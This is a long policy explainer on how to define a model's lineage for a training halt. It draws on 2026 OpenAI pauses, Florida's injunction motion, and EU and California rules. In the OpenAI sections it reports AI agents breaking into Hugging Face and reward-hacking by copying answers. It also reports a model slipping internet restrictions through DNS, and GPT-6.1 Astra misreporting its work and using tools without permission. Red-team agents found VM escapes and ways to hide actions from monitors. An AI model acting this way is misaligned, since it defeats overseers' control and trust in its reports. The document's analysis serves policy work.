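# Which models a training halt on one AI developer covers: defining a model's lineage

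## What a lineage-bound halt is and why it needs a definition

A lineage-bound halt is a rule that stops one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) from training a particular model and the models that belong with it, but lets the developer continue its other training. The halt begins when tests show that the particular model, called the trigger model, has crossed a capability trigger, which is an ability fixed in advance, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Unlike a general moratorium, which would stop every leading developer at once, a lineage-bound halt would stop only the work in which something dangerous was found through testing.

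A model's lineage is the set of models and training runs that the halt treats as belonging with the trigger model. This set is hard to define because developers copy their models, train them further, merge them, use them to teach smaller ones and build new ones from the same plans. Somebody has to decide which of the resulting models and runs the halt covers.

### How developers build a frontier model

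Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are large neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are random when training starts. In pre-training, the first and largest training run, the developer feeds the network large amounts of text, code and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model develops its foundational abilities.

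During pre-training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, usually weaker than the finished one, and training can resume from it or branch off in a new direction. The weights at the end of pre-training are the base model.

Everything the developer does to the same weights afterwards is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high score. A developer can turn one base model into several products by post-training it several times. A developer may also make a small, cheap version by distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can have the same brand name as its teacher but share none of its weights,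 so product names are a poor guide to descent.

### What sets off the halt, and what it forbids

Capability triggers come from the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve companies had set capability thresholds, and eight had stated conditions for halting development. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

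Companies usually test a model at several stages or in several versions. Under the policies that METR compared, Meta tested a first checkpoint, Microsoft tested during pre-training, after it and again before release, and Google DeepMind could test several candidates for one version of a model. OpenAI measured dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses a request, which could mean building a separate variant. The weights that trigger a halt may therefore be ones that no customer will ever use. Read literally, a halt on "the model" could apply to the test variant but not to the product.

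A trigger can also be broader than a list of dangerous skills. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits that would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.91 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and 0.69 means about 50%.

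The measure has known weaknesses. On the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a naive comparison misleading. Exame also notes that post-training can add ability without changing a figure taken at the end of pre-training. This matters for a lineage-bound halt because the choice of trigger affects which model is singled out. A perplexity trigger would go off during pre-training and single out a base model and everything later built on it. A test of weapon-making skill might go off only after post-training, and so single out just one of several products of that base.

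The choice of which activities the developer must then stop is separate. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) lists four: developing the model, deploying it, giving access to similar models already released, and publishing related research. A training halt covers only development. The developer stops current training runs, does not start scheduled ones, and does no more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the model. Customers can keep using models already on sale unless another rule prevents it.

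Even a halt on the failing model itself needs an exception, because Alaga and Schuett would stop all fine-tuning of that model but also name fine-tuning as one way to make it safe enough for work to resume. They also repeat earlier advice from Shevlane and colleagues that developers should plan in advance which other projects will use the computers freed by the halt. A lineage definition has to settle which projects may use them.

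### One model, its lineage, or everything the developer trains

A halt on one developer could cover only the model that triggered it, that model's lineage, or everything the developer trains. Companies and researchers have tried versions of all three since 2023, mostly without saying much about exactly which models are covered.

Early policies applied a halt to a single model. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computation that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold below the dangerous level by a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that training could continue safely during testing. If a model reached the threshold before the matching safety measures were ready,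 the company would pause "training and deployment of that model". If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

That policy is no longer in force, and its main text had no rule for successor models. Anthropic promised in general terms to pause scaling whenever its safety work fell behind, but it did not say whether a pause on one model would also cover a second model built from the same base or a new training run on the same data. Such a run would have been tested separately, on its own schedule.

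Alaga and Schuett tried to close this gap in the same month. Their scheme has five steps: developers test their models; a developer whose model fails pauses; other developers hear of the failure and pause too; the first developer investigates and adds safeguards; and work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold. To keep the same ability from emerging elsewhere, each pause extends to "similar" models. Similarity might mean a similar architecture, size, amount of training data or amount of compute, but they left open how to measure it. They do not list descent among the criteria. Size and architecture are unreliable signs of descent, because unconnected companies can build models that match in both, and a student model distilled from a dangerous one can be a tenth of its size.

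Anthropic later tried comparing abilities. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as quoted by METR, if the company could not yet secure a model, it would not train others with "comparable or greater capabilities". It would check a new model's abilities during pre-training and pause if they matched those of the unsecured model. A developer can at least measure abilities, but this rule would have stopped an unrelated model of equal strength and allowed a weaker descendant that was one round of post-training away from the same ability.

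Microsoft made one of the broadest commitments, promising to "pause development and deployment" if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Anthropic also moved to a broader commitment when it gave up its earlier pledge. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay "AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. The commitment is not tied to any particular run or family of models, and the words "as needed" leave the extent of the delay to the company.

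In practice, halts can be narrower than that. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). UA.News reported that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research inside the company continued.

### The missed run and the wrongly stopped run

Any definition of lineage can go wrong in two ways. It can allow a training run that carries the danger forward, or forbid one that doesn't.

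Missed runs can defeat the halt, because the developer can follow the rule exactly and still reach the same dangerous ability a few months later under another name. Wrongly stopping runs costs money, holds back useful products, and may also reduce safety. Anthropic gave a safety reason like this for dropping its unconditional pledge, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, and it counts against any halt on a single developer, however well defined. But it is stronger against a halt that covers more of the developer's work.

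Widening a definition generally means fewer missed runs but more wrongly stopped ones. Which error is worse depends on the ability that triggered the halt. If that ability could help kill millions of people, a regulator will accept many wrongly stopped runs to avoid one missed run. For a milder ability, it will accept fewer.

A halt needs a definition of lineage because no cheap, reliable test can show, before training begins, whether a model will have the ability in question. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that developers could not put an upper bound on what a generative model can do, and that testing in the middle of training was difficult because some abilities appear only after fine-tuning. Since tests can come too late or miss an ability, a model's descent serves as a substitute, giving a reason to stop a run before anyone can measure what it will produce.

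Whether it is a good substitute depends on what carries the danger from one model to the next, and the early texts suggest three possibilities. The first is the weights. Anthropic's 2023 plan to lock them down, or even delete them, makes most sense if the danger comes with possession of the weights file. On that view, a halt should cover copies of the file and models trained further from it, but not a new model trained from random weights.

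The danger may instead lie in the ability itself, in any model that has it. Anthropic wrote in the same policy that its danger level was meant to describe a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not safety training kept the model from using them. Descent would then only be evidence that a model has the ability. Training should stop on a distant relative that has it, but could continue on a direct descendant that has verifiably lost it.

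The carrier may instead be the recipe for producing the ability, meaning the data, code, settings and know-how behind a model, apart from its weights. Anthropic planned to restrict its training techniques to staff who needed them, to avoid the spread of dangerous models. Alaga and Schuett wanted to stop related publications so that other groups could not quickly build a model like the one that failed. If they are right, deleting the weights achieves little while the recipe survives. But part of the recipe is what researchers know, and a halt that covers their knowledge soon restricts what they may work on. Alaga and Schuett were less sure about pausing research than about pausing its publication.

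### Twelve cases

A definition that sounds sensible can give odd results when applied to an actual training run, so it helps to test it on a fixed set of runs. Suppose a developer trained a model, M, with 3×10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) of pre-training and 1×10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, and M then crossed the capability trigger.

In 2023 Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain one through extra post-training worth less than 1% of the total training cost. By comparison, reinforcement learning took up a quarter of the computation used to train M. M's base model may therefore differ greatly from M in ability, even though M was trained directly from it.

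In the cases below, a sibling is another model built from M's base model, and a restart is a new run from random weights that reuses M's recipe.

1. The developer still has a checkpoint of M from 60% of the way through pre-training, at about 1.8×10^26 operations.
2. The developer goes back to M's base model and gives it new reinforcement learning.
3. The developer trains M itself for another 1.5×10^26 operations, which brings the total to 5.5×10^26.
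4. The developer merges M with a sibling by combining their weights, number by number, into one new model.
5. The developer has a sibling that it built from the same base before M crossed the trigger.
6. The developer trains a small student on M's outputs.
7. The developer trains a new model from random weights, and M wrote 20% of the training data.
8. The developer carries out a restart and keeps every output of M out of the training data.
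9. The developer trains a smaller model of a different design.
10. Another firm holds a copy of M under licence and fine-tunes it.
11. A subsidiary of the developer starts a training run of its own with M's recipe.
12. Fifteen of the researchers who built M leave to found a start-up, which begins training models.

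## How the halts of 2026 were worded

OpenAI halted parts of its own training twice in 2026, and in September the state of Florida asked a court to stop the company from developing any new model without outside approval. Neither OpenAI nor Florida defined a lineage. OpenAI chose what to stop by a model's purpose, size, name or ability, or by the kind of work a run involved, and Florida named only the company. The wording shows which units people use when they have to write a halt quickly, and which runs each unit does not cover.

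### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The research model was the main driver.

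OpenAI first responded by stopping a type of activity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026, describes how the company paused inference (running a trained model to get outputs). The pause applied to frontier models in OpenAI's research clusters, wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. Staff then reviewed the computing jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

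On 7 August OpenAI separately concluded that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have "Critical" cyber abilities. In the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that level includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule the level out, and added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The framework had committed the company to pausing model development at the Critical threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra therefore came close to being a trigger model in the sense used here, although OpenAI suspected the ability before confirming it.

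The halt that followed was not a halt on Astra, though. The post of 18 August contains several limits, each defined differently.

The main halt was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's "latest models intended for deployment". "Latest" doesn't specify a date or generation. "Intended for deployment" depends on the company's plans and excludes models meant only for internal research, the kind that had led the July break-in. (The earlier pause on inference did apply in research clusters, so such a model was still partly restricted.) A developer could also train a model for research and later decide to sell it. A pause in reinforcement learning also doesn't stop pre-training, so OpenAI could have kept building its next base model during those two weeks without violating the pause.

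OpenAI also kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. This limit is very clear inside the company, since only one run can be the largest, but outsiders cannot see the schedule that determines which run that is. The hold would not cover a run from the same base model at two-thirds of the size, or two half-sized runs done one after the other.

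Under the security rule, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for work "involving Astra or cyber models" and for all other cyber-related work. The rule partly worked as a halt, though it was not written as one, because many Astra jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the new standard. (An environment is the computer system, real or simulated, in which a model practises its tasks.) Safety and alignment work was first in the queue, which amounts to the kind of exception any training halt needs.

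The phrase combines a family name with a type of model, and the extension adds a type of work. OpenAI wrote of "Astra models" but gave no rule for which models belong to the family. If a developer trains a small student model on Astra's outputs, the work plainly involves Astra while Astra is generating the training data. Once the data are stored, the developer could argue that training the student involves only a file. The cyber part of the phrase is too broad, since it would apply to a weak, unrelated model being trained to find bugs.

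The last limit was based on capability. OpenAI required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on "models of Sol capability or higher". If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors. A capability limit like this has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's 2025 rule on comparable capabilities, but a developer cannot escape it by renaming the model.

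A capability line can still become ambiguous if later models share the reference model's name. In August, "Sol" presumably meant GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the July attack. By the end of September, OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone applying the August rule in October would have had to choose between three models and decide which abilities to compare before measuring anything. A usable capability line would state a score on a fixed test.

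The wording closest to a definition of lineage appeared in a news report, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In its summary, OpenAI said it had paused some frontier training, including training related to "Astra and future versions". This wording links Astra only to later models, so it would not cover a checkpoint saved before Astra was finished (case 1) or a sibling already built from the same base (case 5). "Version" is also as hard to define as "family". A restart that reuses Astra's recipe might be a future version or a new model.

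OpenAI's findings about the July attack give some reason to doubt that a family of models was the right thing to stop. Axios reported that the company's investigation found evidence that its own training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and in some cases they earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to get at the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. If faults like this come from the tasks and the scoring, any model put through the same training could pick them up, whatever its lineage. In that case, it makes more sense to stop using the training environment until it is fixed.

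### The September pause

On 20 September a model in training found a way around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Its task was to identify a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the model tested its network access and found a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), citing OpenAI's own report, says that the run did not stop automatically as it should have. This left staff unsure whether to stop it, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

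OpenAI then announced two halts, one much broader than the other. It permanently ended one model's training: "We will not resume training this particular model". It also paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models".

The permanent halt is the narrowest one possible, but its boundary is still unclear. If OpenAI continued training from a 19 September checkpoint with different tasks, it might be resuming the same model or starting a sibling. Either way, the halt as worded does not cover the base model. OpenAI abandoned the model even though, by its own account, the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly. This suggests that OpenAI did not trust more training of the same kind to fix the model, but it said nothing in its statement about other models trained on the same tasks.

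The scope of the temporary halt depends on two loose phrases. One is "with tool-use", which may limit training, evaluation and inference, or only inference. Business Standard read it the second way and reported a pause on "all training, evaluation and tool-based use". If the phrase limits all three, pre-training was never paused, because a model in pre-training uses no tools. OpenAI's later statements do not quite settle the point. In a message of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that it had "paused frontier training" but listed only reinforcement learning and inference as having resumed, which is consistent with a halt that never covered pre-training.

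"Most capable models" is a ranking without a cut-off. It might mean one model or ten, and an unchanged model can drop out of the group when the developer builds a stronger one. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, stated that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI then planned to release in October. If so, either its training was already over or OpenAI did not count its next major release among its most capable models, perhaps because unreleased research models ranked above it.

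To end the pause, OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the containment gap and to do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It gave the red-teaming to teams of agents, which found unknown flaws in open-source software, ways out of the virtual machines meant to hold them, and hidden channels for communicating with one another. According to the company's post, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of the weaknesses led to the live internet, but the agents found no route that they could trivially exploit while hiding it from the monitors. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

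The pause could end without any model losing an ability. This kind of halt hardly needs a definition of lineage, because it treats the danger as coming from where and how models are trained, which more secure training is enough to address. More secure training would not be enough if the halt were triggered by a model's ability to help build weapons, because a buyer of the finished model could use that ability however securely the developer had trained it.

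The limits OpenAI has kept since then follow the same logic. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The rule applies to frontier models of any lineage. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

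All of this is hard to check from outside the company. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, about three weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed the company's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The effectiveness of a halt defined by environment depends on how well that environment is contained, and here the developer was the main judge of that.

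### GPT-6.1 Astra and the trouble with names

On 28 September, while the training pause was still in force, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessors. It misreported what it had and hadn't done, and it used outside tools and services without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called this a delay, while Engadget called it a cancellation. OpenAI stopped the release because of how the model behaved, and no capability trigger was involved.

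OpenAI kept the base model. Engadget reported that the company would use it for future generations of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This closely matches case 2 on the list of twelve. The plan's success depends partly on whether the fault arose in post-training or was already in the base model.

A version number labels a release, so a halt that names only a version number leaves nearly all training running. The developer still has the base model, the intermediate checkpoints and the finished weights. It can continue training from any of them, let its employees use the finished model, generate training data with it, or distil it into a smaller one. It can then sell the result as GPT-6.2. None of this would break a promise to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI never claimed that it would, and withholding a version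 is a reasonable way to keep a faulty product from customers. But a training halt defined by version number would be close to useless, because the developer could satisfy it by choosing a new number.

OpenAI's other models show how little names reveal about descent. The company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.1 Sol arrived at OpenAI's developer conference the day after the Astra announcement, as reported in TMTPost's *连新旗舰模型都不敢发，OpenAI到底在怕什么？*. It shares its number with the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and its family name with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack. It might share weights with one of them, both or neither, and it might also be a student of GPT-6.1 Astra. A halt on "GPT-6.1" would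 have stopped it and a halt on "Astra" would not, but both results would have depended on its name rather than on how OpenAI built it.

### Florida's motion

Also on 28 September, James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, asked a state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the court decides the underlying case, begun on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities (OpenAI Global, OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Group and OpenAI Holdings) and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, Florida wants to bar them from "developing any artificial intelligence models without independent third-party guardrails and approval". Most of the other requests concern ChatGPT. They would keep it from minors, limit the collection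 of children's data, and stop OpenAI from describing it as safe or reliable.

This halt binds the defendants and requires approval for every new model they develop, so there is no need to ask which model descends from which. A small model of a different design (case 9) would need approval just as a direct continuation of M (case 3) would. An outside firm that fine-tunes a licensed copy (case 10), researchers who leave to found a start-up (case 12) and a new subsidiary are not among the defendants, so whether the order could bind them would depend on the general law of injunctions.

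The wording in the press reports leaves unclear whether fine-tuning an existing model counts as developing one, whether a simple spam filter is an artificial intelligence model, and who the third party would be and what it would have to check. The approval requirement softens the halt, because an approver could allow harmless runs case by case instead of relying on a definition. That could reduce the number of wrongly stopped runs, but the approver would still have to judge each run before there was a model to test.

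The motion's grounds are also weakly linked to its remedy. Florida relies on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. The state argues that it need only show it is likely to win, and need not prove irreparable harm, because the law expressly provides for injunctions, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Such a law more obviously covers misleading customers about ChatGPT than a training run inside the company's data centres.

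Geography also limits what a Florida order could cover. The provision that Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* doubts that an order would have force beyond the state's borders. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and training takes place wherever the computers are. Perhaps for this reason, The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) describes the motion as a bar on releasing new models in Florida. The requests that WLRN and WPTV list are about development, but a ban on release within the state, which would not restrict training at all, is probably closer to what a Florida judge could enforce.

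OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but federal judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. The court had not yet ruled on the injunction request when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported the filing.

Florida emphasized OpenAI's own warnings. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote, in a passage quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a strong objection to Florida's order, which would bind OpenAI and none of its rivals. It is weaker against a lineage-bound halt written as a general rule, because the rule would cover the whole industry even though each halt bound a single company.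 Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would still apply.

### The wordings by unit

The table sorts these wordings by the unit each one uses. Only "this particular model" and "Astra and future versions" identify training by its connection to a specific earlier model, and neither comes with a rule for tracing that connection. In the first four rows, the developer controls the fact that decides whether a run is covered, because it can change a model's name, purpose or place in the schedule without altering the weights. Outsiders could in principle check the deciding facts in the last three rows if they had access to the models and the machines.

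| Unit | Operative words | What decides whether a run is covered | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model or run | "this particular model"; "largest planned frontier RL run" | The developer's own records and schedule | The base model, earlier checkpoints, smaller runs |
| A version number | GPT-6.1 Astra | The name chosen for a release | All training |
| A named family | "Astra or cyber models"; "Astra and future versions" | The developer's naming habits | The same weights under another name |
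| A purpose | "latest models intended for deployment" | The developer's plans | Models for internal research |
| A capability rank or line | "most capable models"; "Sol capability or higher" | Tests, once somebody fixes a cut-off | Weaker descendants |
| A type of work or environment | "tool-use (defined broadly)"; no live internet access | The technical set-up of the run | Any model, in a permitted set-up |
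| A developer | "any artificial intelligence models" | The list of defendants | Other companies, including those that hold copies |

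## How existing laws decide whether a changed model is still the same model

Lawmakers in Europe and California have written rules for connecting one model to another, but the halts of 2026 had no such rules. The European and Californian rules determine who must document a model, test it and answer for it after somebody has trained it further. They don't stop anyone from training a model, but somebody drafting a halt would probably start from one of them, and some would have perverse results in a halt.

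Definitions of "model" give little help in deciding whether a changed model is still the same one. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched regulations, standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (essentially the weights) and its architecture, the design of the network. This separates the model from the software around it, but it would be far too strict as a test of whether a model is still the same, because every training step changes the weights and would therefore create a new model.

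### Europe's rule for the original developer

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The duties are heavier if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not specify when further training turns one model into another, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they don't bind the courts.

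Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), the original provider's later development never creates a new model.

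A halt on "the model" in this sense would cover five of the twelve cases. The early checkpoint (case 1), new reinforcement learning on the base model (case 2), continued training of M (case 3), the merger with a sibling (case 4) and the sibling itself (case 5) all come from one pre-training run. The developer could not avoid the halt by changing a version number or going back to the base model. The rule would also wrongly stop some runs. If M gained the dangerous ability only in its last round of reinforcement learning, the halt would still cover a sibling without that training, which may be harmless.

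Under this rule, a developer that starts again from random weights has a new model, even if the code and data are identical to M's. The restart in case 8 could therefore begin the day after the halt, though the developer would have to repeat 3×10^26 operations of pre-training. This does little harm in ordinary regulation, because the same duties apply to the new model, but in a halt it would end the prohibition.

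The guidelines also give no figure for a "large" run. A developer could enlarge M's network, keep the old weights inside it, train it for months and claim that this was a new pre-training run. The phrase "downstream of this large pre-training run" counts against that claim, but none of the Commission's examples settles the question.

The small student in case 6 is harder to classify. It comes after M's pre-training and learns from M, but its own training might count as a new pre-training run. Under the rules for counting computation, a provider that merges models or reuses old weights must add the computation that trained them to the new model's total, but it need not add the computation that trained a teacher whose outputs it used for distillation.

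The provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including samples it discards. In case 7, where M generated 20% of a new model's training data, the provider would count the compute used to generate that data but none of the 4×10^26 operations used to train M. If it published the data, it would not have to count the generation compute either, because the Commission accepts that others may be unable to distinguish published synthetic data from other public text. A halt that relied on this accounting would track shared weights well but miss most of what one model passes to another through its outputs.

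### The one-third rule for outside firms

The Commission uses a different test when an outside firm modifies a model without acting for the original provider. The firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. The Commission made the threshold a proportion because training on the same amount of new data takes more computation for a larger model.

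The European Commission calls the threshold high in its answers to common questions and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do must document only what they changed, unless the model poses systemic risk. The threshold is meant to spare small firms that adapt someone else's model.

A third of M's training computation is about 1.33×10^26 operations. A licensee that fine-tunes M (case 10) will usually use far less, so its version will still count as M. But the result can change if the licensee does not know M's training computation and cannot estimate it. The European Commission then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

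The fallback lowers the threshold for M by a factor of 40. A licensee that trains its copy with 10^25 operations adds 2.5% to M's training computation, well below a third. But if the licensee has not been told M's total and cannot work it out, the same training makes it the provider of a modified model. This is cautious in European law, because it gives an uninformed modifier more duties. Under a halt that covers M and exempts new models, however, the developer could help its licensees escape the halt by keeping M's training computation secret.

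Measurement error also matters when a modification is close to the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts estimates of training computation that the provider believes are accurate within 30%. If the developer reports 4×10^26 operations for M, the true figure could be as high as 5.2×10^26. A modification of 1.5×10^26 operations would then be 29% of the original instead of 37.5%, which is below the threshold.

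The July 2025 rules appear to be current, though the evidence is incomplete. In May 2026 the European Commission's website still gave 18 July 2025 as the guidelines' publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm update, dates guidelines for general-purpose models to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold and mentions no new rule on modification. The second date may be a typo for 18 July 2025.

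### California's vetoed definition of a derivative

California came closer to writing a definition of lineage into law. The legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it in September. The bill would have applied to a "covered model", initially defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

The bill defined a "covered model derivative" as an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy altered after training by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million using no more than 3×10^25 operations. Fine-tuning that used more computation than that created a new covered model.

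Earlier drafts set this threshold at 25% of the original model's training computation. For M, that would be 10^26 operations, while the final threshold is 7.5% of M's total. Because the final threshold is a fixed number of operations, it becomes a smaller share of the original training computation as models grow. More modifications would therefore have counted as new models over time unless a state agency raised the threshold, which the bill allowed from 2027.

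The drafts also explicitly excluded independently trained models. The final definition has no such clause, but one is hardly necessary, because every kind of derivative starts with a copy. Neither a restart (case 8) nor a student trained from random weights (case 6) copies any weights from M. The drafters required the developer's safety tests to consider whether a covered model could be used to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm, but they did not call the second model a derivative.

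Read literally, the definition also leaves out cheap fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model, unless someone also combines it with other software. The drafters may not have intended this, but it would be a serious gap in a halt, because a little fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already nearly has.

The bill's closest equivalent to a halt was "full shutdown". Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to stop the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives it controlled. The developer also had to describe in its safety plan when it would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

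The bill sensibly limits a full shutdown to copies under the developer's control, since a company cannot switch off a file on somebody else's computers. But this would leave the licensee in case 10 free to continue. The bill is also unclear on whether stopping "the training of a covered model" would include a different covered model, such as a restart of M.

### Training enough to escape

Case 3 shows what can go wrong when a halt adopts one of these thresholds. The developer adds 1.5×10^26 operations to M's original 4×10^26, an increase of 37.5%. The table shows how much further training would reach each threshold.

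| Rule | Line for M | Share of M's training |
|---|---|---|
| European one-third rule, M's total known | 1.33×10^26 operations | 33.3% |
| SB 1047, earlier draft | 1×10^26 operations | 25% |
| SB 1047, final text | 3×10^25 operations | 7.5% |
| European fallback, M's total unknown | 3.3×10^24 operations | 0.8% |

Case 3 exceeds all of these thresholds. In the laws themselves, crossing a threshold adds responsibility. If an outside firm crosses the European threshold while modifying a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the firm must notify the Commission. SB 1047 would have imposed a separate, full set of duties for the new covered model. Under these rules, nobody could escape regulation by training a model for longer.

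A halt on "M and its derivatives" would reverse the effect. Under SB 1047's definition, the developer would break the halt by adding 2×10^25 operations to M at a cost of over $10 million, but not by adding 1.5×10^26. The halt would therefore allow the larger run, which is more likely to strengthen the dangerous ability. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi described the compute threshold much as a developer under such a halt would read it, as the level fine-tunes had to reach "to become non-derivative".

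Timing is also a problem, because a run meant to add 1.5×10^26 operations has added almost none on its first day. If only completed training counts, the run breaches the halt at first and becomes lawful some weeks later. If planned training counts, the developer can announce a huge run and stop early, once it has the model it wanted.

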